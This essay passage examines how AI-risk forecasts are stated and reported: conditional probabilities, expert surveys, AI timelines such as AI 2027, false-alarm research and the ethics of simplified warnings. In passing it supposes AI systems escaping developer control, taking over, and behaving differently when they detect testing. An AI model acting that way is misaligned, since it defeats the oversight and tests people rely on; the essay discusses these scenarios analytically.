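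The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the tobacco companies were disputing good evidence, whereas the doubt about AI catastrophe is real. But an AI company could quote a scientist's "we don't know" as a reason to wait, and a campaigner could quote it as a reason for a ban, though ignorance alone justifies neither. A speaker can make both misuses harder by stating the doubt in both directions: "Nobody can show that the chance is as high as 10% or that it is below 1%."

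## Conditional probabilities and warnings that prevent what they predict

An AI company that wants governments to wait and a campaigner who wants a ban disagree about how much limits on AI would reduce the danger. A single probability of catastrophe doesn't settle their disagreement, because it depends on a guess about whether governments will impose limits.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that governments will agree on a coordinated slowdown of AI development. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% if they do and 30% if they don't. These are conditional probabilities, because each assumes that something else happens. Her overall probability is their average, weighted by how likely she thinks each future is:

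0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 30% = 2% + 15% = 17%

The 17% correctly summarizes her beliefs, but it is not her estimate of the risk either with a slowdown or without one. It also doesn't show that she thinks the risk is 26 percentage points lower with a slowdown, which is what a government would most want to know. The table compares her with three colleagues.

| Person | Chance of a slowdown | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
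|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 50% | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| A colleague who trusts governments to act | 80% | 4% | 30% | 9.2% |
| A colleague who doesn't | 10% | 4% | 30% | 27.4% |
| A colleague who thinks a slowdown would be useless | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

In a newspaper, the second and third people would seem to hold very different views about AI, but they disagree only about politics. The fourth states the same overall figure as the researcher but has no reason to support a slowdown.

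An overall figure can also change without any news about the technology itself. If governments signed an agreement, the researcher's estimate would fall from 17% to 4%, and a journalist might wrongly report that she had changed her mind about the technology.

A conditional probability doesn't always measure what a policy would achieve, because governments may be more likely to slow AI development if AI proves hard to control. Suppose a slowdown would always halve the risk of catastrophe, from 60% to 30% if control is hard and from 4% to 2% if it is easy. If control is hard in 80% of the futures with a slowdown but in only 20% of those without one, the risk is 24.4% with a slowdown and 15.2% without. The slowdown looks harmful because it happens more often in futures where control is hard. A speaker describing the effect of a policy should therefore say how much the policy would cut the risk,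 not how high the risk is in futures where the policy is adopted.

### Conditions in real warnings

Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate, as Newport quotes it, has no condition attached, so it presumably allows for everything that companies and governments might do in that time. Paul Christiano's warning from the same week applies only if people build superintelligence and do so without more robust alignment. Someone sure that nobody will ever build superintelligence could still agree with the warning.

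At a public lecture in November, Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He put the overall chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes both figures but opens by suggesting that the odds of averting a takeover in the next year or so may be no better than a coin toss. Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless path and had not attached a date to them.

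Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the testing organisation METR, stated the condition in the same sentence as the number. In an open letter to his family on 26 November, he wrote that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" the chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity before the end of 2030 was similar to a coin toss. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, left the condition out. Even readers who see the condition can't work out Jurkovic's overall estimate. If he thought a slowdown had a 40% chance of happening and would remove the danger entirely, his overall estimate would be 30%.

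Some forecasts come with conditions that are too vague to be useful. Three days after his resignation post, Jacob Coxon told a celebrity news programme that there was a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years. According to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), this estimate applies if AI companies "don't get things in check". The phrase may be the reporter's, and nobody could tell when a company had got things in check. Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the ten-year risk at one in three and added, "It depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026)). He proposed slowing the largest training runs, but a listener would also need to know how much he thought that would reduce the risk.

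A call for action can also look like a condition of a forecast. In September 2026 a headline in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi warned that humans could face extinction within three years and added that an OpenAI safety expert wanted regulation quickly. Readers couldn't tell whether the three-year forecast assumed no regulation.

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong, by which he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control. Ryuta Hamamoto, who writes for the company TIMEWELL, points out that many people took this for the chance of extinction, which is only one of the outcomes it covers. Kokotajlo has also discussed "Plan A", under which each country would regulate its own AI companies and could verify what the others were doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who wrote the plan give it,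 or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

If the 70% is an overall figure and both estimates refer to the same outcome, a reader can calculate the risk without Plan A. It is about 73% if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, and about 84% if it has a 20% chance. In either case, Kokotajlo would expect the plan to remove most of the danger.

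### A survey of two futures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge AI risks under two assumptions. Between September and November 2025, they ran three rounds of a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

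The experts' average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 risks under business as usual, but for only five with pragmatic mitigations. The table shows some of the largest reductions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
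| AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%, were the other two risks that stayed above 10%.

A "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. This threshold is far below extinction, since a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

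The drop from 18 risks to five makes the precautions look more effective than the experts thought they were. A risk that fell from 10.5% to 9.5% would leave the list, and all 24 risks remained above 5%. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept their description of the precautions brief, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

No one can add the risks together either. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they think the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Their figure for each risk also averages the answers of only 34 to 163 people, some of whom had volunteered for the study, perhaps because they were worried.

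The experts gave no probability that governments and companies would adopt the mitigations, so the study has two conditional figures for each risk and no overall one. Conditional figures are the right kind for a government deciding what to do, because it needs to compare the futures it can choose between. An expert's guess about which one it will choose doesn't help it decide.

### Fatalism and bargaining

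Some people object that an overall figure encourages listeners to give up. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading idea, because people's choices could make disaster almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions couldn't change the outcome. He thinks it is mainly useful as marketing, since a forceful number from a respected person makes others stop and think.

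An overall probability doesn't logically imply that anyone is helpless. The researcher's 17% includes an even chance that governments act, and it would fall if they did. But people mostly hear percentages about things they can't influence, such as tomorrow's rain, so they may well assume they can't influence this risk either. Nielsen's objection is strongest when the speaker helps to run an AI company, because a chief executive who puts the risk at 25% is partly forecasting his own behaviour.

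Nobody seems to have tested whether overall figures make people more fatalistic than conditional ones. Most Americans in Coleman and colleagues' surveys thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, so they didn't start out as fatalists. In a related case, Klainerman gives anecdotal evidence that many young mathematicians wonder whether to continue their careers now that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, has predicted superhuman AI mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls such confident predictions irresponsible, although a forecast can be both demoralising and correct.

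Conditional figures can sound like bargaining. "The risk is 30%, or 4% if you pass this law" resembles a demand backed by a threat, especially when the speaker's employer is building the dangerous product. Newport read Hubinger's post as a threat even though it gave no conditional figures. Listeners may also suspect that a campaigner chose the two numbers to make a favoured policy look good.

A speaker can reduce that suspicion by giving figures that don't make the policy look good. Kokotajlo's 15% is a good example because it is close to the one-in-six chance of losing at Russian roulette, and few people would invent such a number to sell a plan. Giving estimates for policies the speaker opposes also helps.

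Stating both conditional figures can also explain behaviour that otherwise looks hypocritical. Wilkins asks why people who believe in the danger don't spend every waking hour tearing out the wires. Someone who thinks the risk depends heavily on how companies build AI has a reason to stay and influence them. Coxon gave this reason for why colleagues who share his fears haven't resigned, though they could hold it sincerely and still be mistaken.

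### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

If a warning leads governments to slow down and no catastrophe follows, many people will conclude that there was never any danger. This is what most people now mean by the prevention paradox. The German virologist Christian Drosten used the term in 2020 for the reaction of people who saw that hospitals weren't full of Covid patients and couldn't understand why the shops had to close.

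The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who introduced the term in 1981, used it differently, to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it. When Britain began mass vaccination against diphtheria, for example, experts estimated that doctors would have to vaccinate about 600 children to save one life. Rose accepted that vaccination worked but wondered how to motivate the other 599 families.

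Rose's version fits extinction badly because a precaution that prevents extinction saves everyone at once, but the popular version fits it well, and the researcher's figures show why. Suppose you think she is as likely to be right as a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% with or without a slowdown, and humanity is still here when the deadline passes.

- If there was no slowdown, she had given survival a 70% chance and the sceptic 99.9%. Your credence in her should fall from 50% to about 41%.
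- If there was a slowdown, she had given survival a 96% chance. Your credence in her should fall only to 49%.

Survival after a slowdown is therefore almost no evidence of who was right. It would be a mistake for critics to call the forecaster a false prophet or for her to claim vindication, because anyone can say their warning prevented a disaster, even if the danger never existed.

### The year 2000 bug and the ozone layer

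Other evidence can sometimes settle whether a warning prevented the harm or was wrong. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and fared about as well. Defenders of the repairs reply that such countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that foreign suppliers had already made.

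The best evidence that the Y2K fault was real came before the deadline, when programmers could set the clock forward on a test machine and watch what went wrong. They also missed some faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The warning was probably right about the danger, but the experience of less prepared countries suggests that some of the money spent on preparation was wasted.

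The case for the ozone warning is stronger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. Scientists have since measured falling levels of ozone-destroying chemicals and early signs of recovery.

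In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if countries had never restricted CFCs. In the simulation, the world lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Nobody can observe that outcome, but the simulation relies on chemistry that scientists have tested. Researchers have no comparable theory for simulating what would happen if countries never restricted AI.

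Nielsen credits urbanisation, birth control and better food production and distribution with averting another feared disaster, the "population bomb". Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book of that name predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Since Ehrlich had said that nothing could prevent the famines, his defenders can't easily argue that his warning prevented them.

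### What to record beforehand

Someone who warns about AI can make a later judgement possible by publishing both conditional probabilities, the chance of the condition, and a definition of the condition that outsiders can check. They should also say what they expect to see on each path before the deadline, and what would prove them wrong even if people heed the warning. A record might read:

"I think there is an even chance that by the end of 2028 the United States and China will both have a legal limit on the computing power used to train an AI model. If they do, I put the chance that AI takes permanent control by 2036 at 4%. If they don't, I put it at 30%, and I expect at least one AI system to escape its developer's control for a month or more by 2031. If researchers build systems above the limit in isolation and can reliably stop them from escaping, my 30% was too high."

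The last sentence describes a way to test the danger without waiting for the disaster, as the programmers did by setting the clock forward. This test is much weaker than theirs, because a capable AI might behave differently when it could tell that it was in isolation.

The record should also give the size of the limit. Otherwise, if governments set a limit so high that no company ever reaches it, the speaker can blame a disaster on the lack of a real limit, or credit the law if no disaster happens.

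## Forecast dates and what happens when they pass

Outsiders can check a warning more easily if it comes with a date, but most dates in the AI debate are forecasts of when AI will reach a named level of ability, not of when a catastrophe will happen. These forecasts are called timelines. The usual level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Careful forecasters have in mind a distribution, a set of probabilities spread over many years, rather than a single year.

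Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster called Maya gives these chances for when AI will beat top experts at every intellectual task.

| When it happens | Chance | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 9% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% (4% a year) | 66% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% (1.6% a year) | 82% |
| 2046–2060 | 8% (about 0.5% a year) | 90% |
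| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

Maya's most likely year for the event (the mode) is 2028, yet she thinks there is a 78% chance that 2028 will end without it. Her median, the date by which she gives the event even odds, is the end of 2031, and she doesn't reach 90% confidence until 2060. The dates are so far apart because the event can't happen in the past but could happen decades from now.

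A journalist could truthfully write "Superhuman AI most likely in 2028, says expert", "Expert gives superhuman AI even odds by 2031" or "Superhuman AI could take until 2060". The first makes the best headline, but it will probably look wrong within two years.

Maya's median will also move if nothing happens. If 2027 and 2028 pass without the event, she has to discard the 22% she gave those years. Half of the remaining 78% is 39%, so her new median is the date when her original cumulative probability reaches 61% (22% + 39%), in late 2034. That is almost three years later than before, although she has learned only that the event didn't happen in those two years. A newspaper might report that she had "delayed" superhuman AI, even though she had kept to her original forecast.

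In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, four years away, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean three to five. He also thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

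### The year in the title of AI 2027

The best-known AI timeline, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story published on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate programming in early 2027 and reach superintelligence about a year later. The story has two endings. In the one Kokotajlo and colleagues thought more likely, companies and governments keep racing, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030, three years after the year in the title.

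*AI 2027* is named for its authors' most likely year for AGI, not their median. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began drafting in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by the time they published. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that shifting the plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

The table shows how the two men's median forecasts for AGI changed. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the forecasters' own organisation, AI Futures Project, published. The April figures follow from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

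| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Journalists treated the title as a prediction from the start. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the story fantastical and pointed out that the AI tools of the day could barely order a burrito. Journalists then reported the later dates as news too. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article from January 2026, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The forecast he had revised was for when AI would be able to program without help. In its headline, Inc. magazine said he had predicted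 that AI would end humanity in 2027.

AI Futures Project complained that such articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and that they compared the old most likely year with a new median or similar estimate. That comparison exaggerated the change, because Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, while measuring from the year in the title gives about three and a half. Some articles also attributed to him a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

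eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) suggested in its headline that AI itself had slowed down. Kokotajlo did think that progress was somewhat slower than in the story. But in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group attributed a delay of three to five years in its model's median for fully automated programming mainly to improvements in the model.

The authors are partly responsible for the confusion. They called the story their "best guess", named it after one year, and waited until November 2025 to add a note to its opening page explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year. They also admit that they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently. Naming an early year has a purpose, because people must prepare for a danger before it arrives, and a one-in-five chance of superhuman AI within two years would justify preparing now. But the authors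 could have conveyed this by stating the chance instead of putting the year in the title.

### How the story compares with events

Because the story is so detailed, critics could check far more than they could have with a bare date. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. At 75%, twelve months of the plot take sixteen months. The result depends on how they combine the measures. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, their February figure was already 75%.

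Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, put the pace at 70–90%. They thought the section on early 2026, which describes AI taking over programming, was very accurate, as was the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it does in the story, and American companies' security was probably worse than predicted. The authors' biggest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would see AI as an important issue, at least according to the survey they chose as a measure.

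The forecast then moved sharply earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. About ten months after newspapers reported that the authors' forecast had been too early, they found that they had since become too cautious.

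All of these forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and relied more on METR's report than on any other evidence. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

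These new forecasts make 2027 a much stronger test than the title did. The title named the year the authors thought most likely, though they considered any single year unlikely. They now all call a superhuman AI researcher likely by the end of 2027, so if none exists by then and nobody has slowed development, they will have been wrong.

Other forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had, as in the 2022 tournament, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses benchmark forecasts for 2025 that were too high.

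### How the question moves the date

Surveys of AI researchers produce very different dates depending on the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues combined researchers' answers into a single distribution for each milestone. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved 13 years earlier in one year, after changing by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

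Grace and her colleagues asked another group about the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the 50% date for machines doing every task. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations. People asked about occupations had first considered specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of practical obstacles. They may also have been thinking of when employers would actually replace workers, although they were asked to consider only feasibility.

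The researchers' dates also depended on how the question was asked. Half estimated the chance of each milestone by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. The other half named the years by which they thought it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave a 50% chance within 34 years and the second within 17. Both figures are below the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with the two methods combined, so the difference between methods doesn't fully explain the fall since 2022.

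The effect doesn't appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have subjective experience. They also used both methods but found no significant difference between the median dates.

Definitions also matter when two people from the same company name dates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean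 AI that can do the intellectual tasks an ordinary person typically can.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | What an ordinary person can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
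| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's, but his standard is also lower, so they may not disagree. Definitions don't explain every difference between forecasts, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

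### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

Ord warns that if a forecast names a year and that year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss the forecasters or the wider community they belong to. He expects to see some of this in 2027. The best evidence on whether false alarms have this effect comes from weather warnings.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to study tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Simmons and Sutter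 inferred from the casualties that people in these areas had responded less to warnings, but they didn't observe the responses themselves.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people less likely to follow advice. Participants repeatedly decided, with advice from a computer program, whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, and they took a large penalty if untreated roads froze. When the program gave more false alarms, people followed its advice less and made worse decisions, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

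Other research gives less reason to worry. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for a 2019 study. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether that person would take shelter, and people who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with technology forecasts. Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable, because residents hear many of them from one official service and soon learn whether each was right. People hear forecast dates for AI from dozens of forecasters and may blame all of them when one is wrong. They may also forget who predicted what before the predicted year ends. LeClerc and Joslyn's result still suggests that a forecaster who gives a probability along with the date will keep more trust than one who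 gives only the date.

### A missed date and a refuted forecast

When an event doesn't happen by the forecast date, how much that counts against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Suppose three people estimate the probability of superhuman AI by the end of 2028. Maya says 22%, an enthusiast says 95% and a sceptic says 1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. If it doesn't happen, your confidence in the enthusiast should fall from 33% to about 3%, and your confidence in the sceptic should rise to 54%. Your confidence in Maya should also rise, to 43%, even though the year she thought most likely has passed.

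In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described how experts whose predictions had failed often insisted that they had only been wrong about the timing. Sometimes they were right, but a forecast can never be proved wrong if the forecaster can always add another few years. The excuse is more credible if the intermediate steps have occurred in the predicted order, only more slowly, as has happened with much of *AI 2027*. It is also reasonable if the forecast assumed that nobody would slow AI down and somebody did.

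Vague probabilities make it hard to tell whether a forecast has failed. Ord quotes Dario Amodei writing in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to arrive in 2026–2027. A month later, Amodei wrote that something similar would come "possibly" by then and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes Anthropic for leaving its probability unclear, and expects the prediction to be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. If no such AI arrives by the end of 2027, that would count against "most likely" but hardly against "possibly". The "almost certainly" forecast can't be tested until the end of 2030.

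Missing a date also doesn't remove the danger, because a forecaster who was 20 years too early about AI's abilities could still be right about what the AI would do. The NESS (2026), an American sceptics' society, calls the timing a small criticism of *AI 2027* and asks whether adding 20 years would make readers feel much better. It should make them feel somewhat better because, as the society also points out, people need time to find solutions.

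### Ways of stating a timeline

Maya could describe her forecast in several ways, and each would affect her listeners differently if the date passed without the event or if the event came early, in 2027.

| What Maya says | If nothing happens by the date | If it happens in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| "Superhuman AI will arrive in 2028" | She is wrong | She looks nearly right, but people who planned for 2028 aren't ready |
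| "2028 is the most likely year" | She expected this, but few listeners know it | The same |
| "There are even odds by the end of 2031" | It counts only modestly against her | Listeners may feel that she told them they had five years |
| "It will probably come between early 2028 and 2060" | She is probably wrong, but nobody can say so until 2060 | It falls outside her range, and listeners had no warning |
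| "There's about one chance in five by the end of 2028, and even odds by the end of 2031" | She can pass the first date without embarrassment | She had warned that it might come soon |
| "It will come within two years of AI taking over all programming at a leading company" | No calendar year can prove her wrong, but people may argue about when the two years began | Listeners had a warning only if they noticed AI taking over the programming |

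Forecasters can also lose trust by predicting an event too late. In a 2015 study of tornado warnings, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it often missed tornadoes, as well as if they thought it raised many false alarms. A forecaster who chooses a late date to avoid embarrassment therefore still risks losing trust, and leaves people unprepared if the event comes earlier.

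Giving two dates, each with its own chance, works best in both cases. Maya can protect herself further by announcing in advance what she will say if the first date passes: "If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, I'll move my even-odds date to about 2034, unless I've learned something new by then." When she moves it, a journalist can check that she is doing what she promised. She should give the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe in a separate sentence, or a headline writer may report 2028 as her predicted date for the catastrophe.

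## The conflict between full honesty and an effective warning

A forecast with two dates, a probability for each and a separate estimate of catastrophe won't fit in most headlines, so a scientist who wants people to hear a warning has a reason to leave out some of the forecast. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem in an October 1989 interview in *Discover* magazine and called it the "double ethical bind".

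Schneider (1996) later reprinted the passage in the newsletter of the American Physical Society. In it, he said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but that they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. Getting that coverage, he said, meant offering "scary scenarios" and "simplified, dramatic statements", with "little mention of any doubts we might have". He thought no formula could resolve this conflict and that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

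### A quotation without its ending

Schneider's critics usually leave out that last sentence. A Detroit News editorial cut it, along with the sentence about the bind. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) compares the full and shortened quotes and reports thousands of copies of the shortened one online.

The economist Julian Simon, in *Resources and Population* (1996), went further and falsely quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the newsletter's editor about the error only after the issue had gone to print. In his reply, Schneider put the invented words in brackets. A 2014 court filing repeated those words without the brackets, left out "I hope that means being both", and cited Schneider's own correction as its source. The website DeSmog shows the texts side by side.

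Simon's argument doesn't depend on the false quotation. He accepted that warnings about real dangers help, and he didn't blame people for honest mistakes. He objected to forecasts that speakers know are exaggerated, and he knew of no evidence that false warnings do more good than harm. Schneider also rejected exaggerating for a good cause. He said he had been criticising the soundbite, not recommending it.

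Some of ClimateSight's readers thought the full passage was nearly as damaging as the shortened one. They had a point, since the passage expresses a hope of being both honest and effective but doesn't explain how. Elsewhere, Schneider advised scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write articles and books for people who want more detail. He also wanted them to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to separate the scientific question of how likely an outcome is from the question of what to do about it, which depends on values.

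One of his metaphors was a loaded die. Greenhouse gases make hot years more likely, but no single throw can prove that the die is loaded. A comparable metaphor for AI might be Russian roulette with a revolver that nobody has been able to inspect. It conveys the stakes and our ignorance of the odds, but wrongly implies that there must be at least one bullet.

### How strong the bind is

Schneider's bind can be stated as an argument with four premises:

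1. The public hears only short messages.
2. Short messages leave out caveats.
3. Leaving out caveats misleads people.
4. Saying nothing also misleads people.

If all four are true, a scientist will mislead the public whatever they do. But each is only partly true.

Most people hear only the short message, but some go on to read the long one. Gowers read Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book and found it better than its reviews had led him to expect. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) points out in *Stephen Schneider and the ‘Double Ethical Bind’ of Climate Change* that scientists can also publish on blogs, where they have all the space they need. But longer texts do little to prevent misquotation. Schneider explained the *Discover* passage at length on his website, and the shortened version still spread.

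Many caveats, such as "I think", "about 10%" and "by 2036", take up only a few words, and Evan Hubinger fitted similar ones into a social media post. The reasons behind a number are harder to fit in. Journalists may also drop a caveat that the speaker included. Schneider complained that reports presented him as certain of the worst when he had given some probability to both severe and mild warming.

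Whether leaving out a caveat misleads people depends on what they would have believed or done had they heard it. A researcher who gives an estimate of 10% can safely leave out that it might be 9% or 11%, but not that they are assuming governments do nothing. One commenter on ClimateSight thought that people who heard all the caveats would wrongly conclude that climate science was shaky. Another replied that leaving them out was "just plain lying". Each could be right about different caveats.

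Curry argues that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence the public and policy, not for those who just discuss their latest findings. Many scientists can therefore avoid it by keeping to their findings, but this works poorly for a researcher who privately thinks their employer's product could kill everyone. If that researcher describes the newest model without mentioning the danger, listeners may reasonably infer that its makers aren't worried.

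Curry also warns that advocacy can damage a scientist's reputation. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), a national survey experiment, found no significant sign that it does.

A speaker can usually be honest in a short message about how large a risk they see and how unsure they are. Honesty and effectiveness conflict when a caveat would fit but would weaken the warning. For example, "Most superforecasters think I'm wrong" is only five words, but research on expert disagreement suggests that a speaker would lose some credibility by saying it.

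### A blunt personal number

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is the best-known blunt number. Robins (2026) put a more exact one in a title, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, about a year after publishing an article with the same title but the number 3.38%. The decimals are false precision, since the estimate grew fivefold in that time. The two titles do show whose belief it is, how strong it is and how much it has changed, but they leave out what counts as doom, when it might happen and what anyone could do about it.

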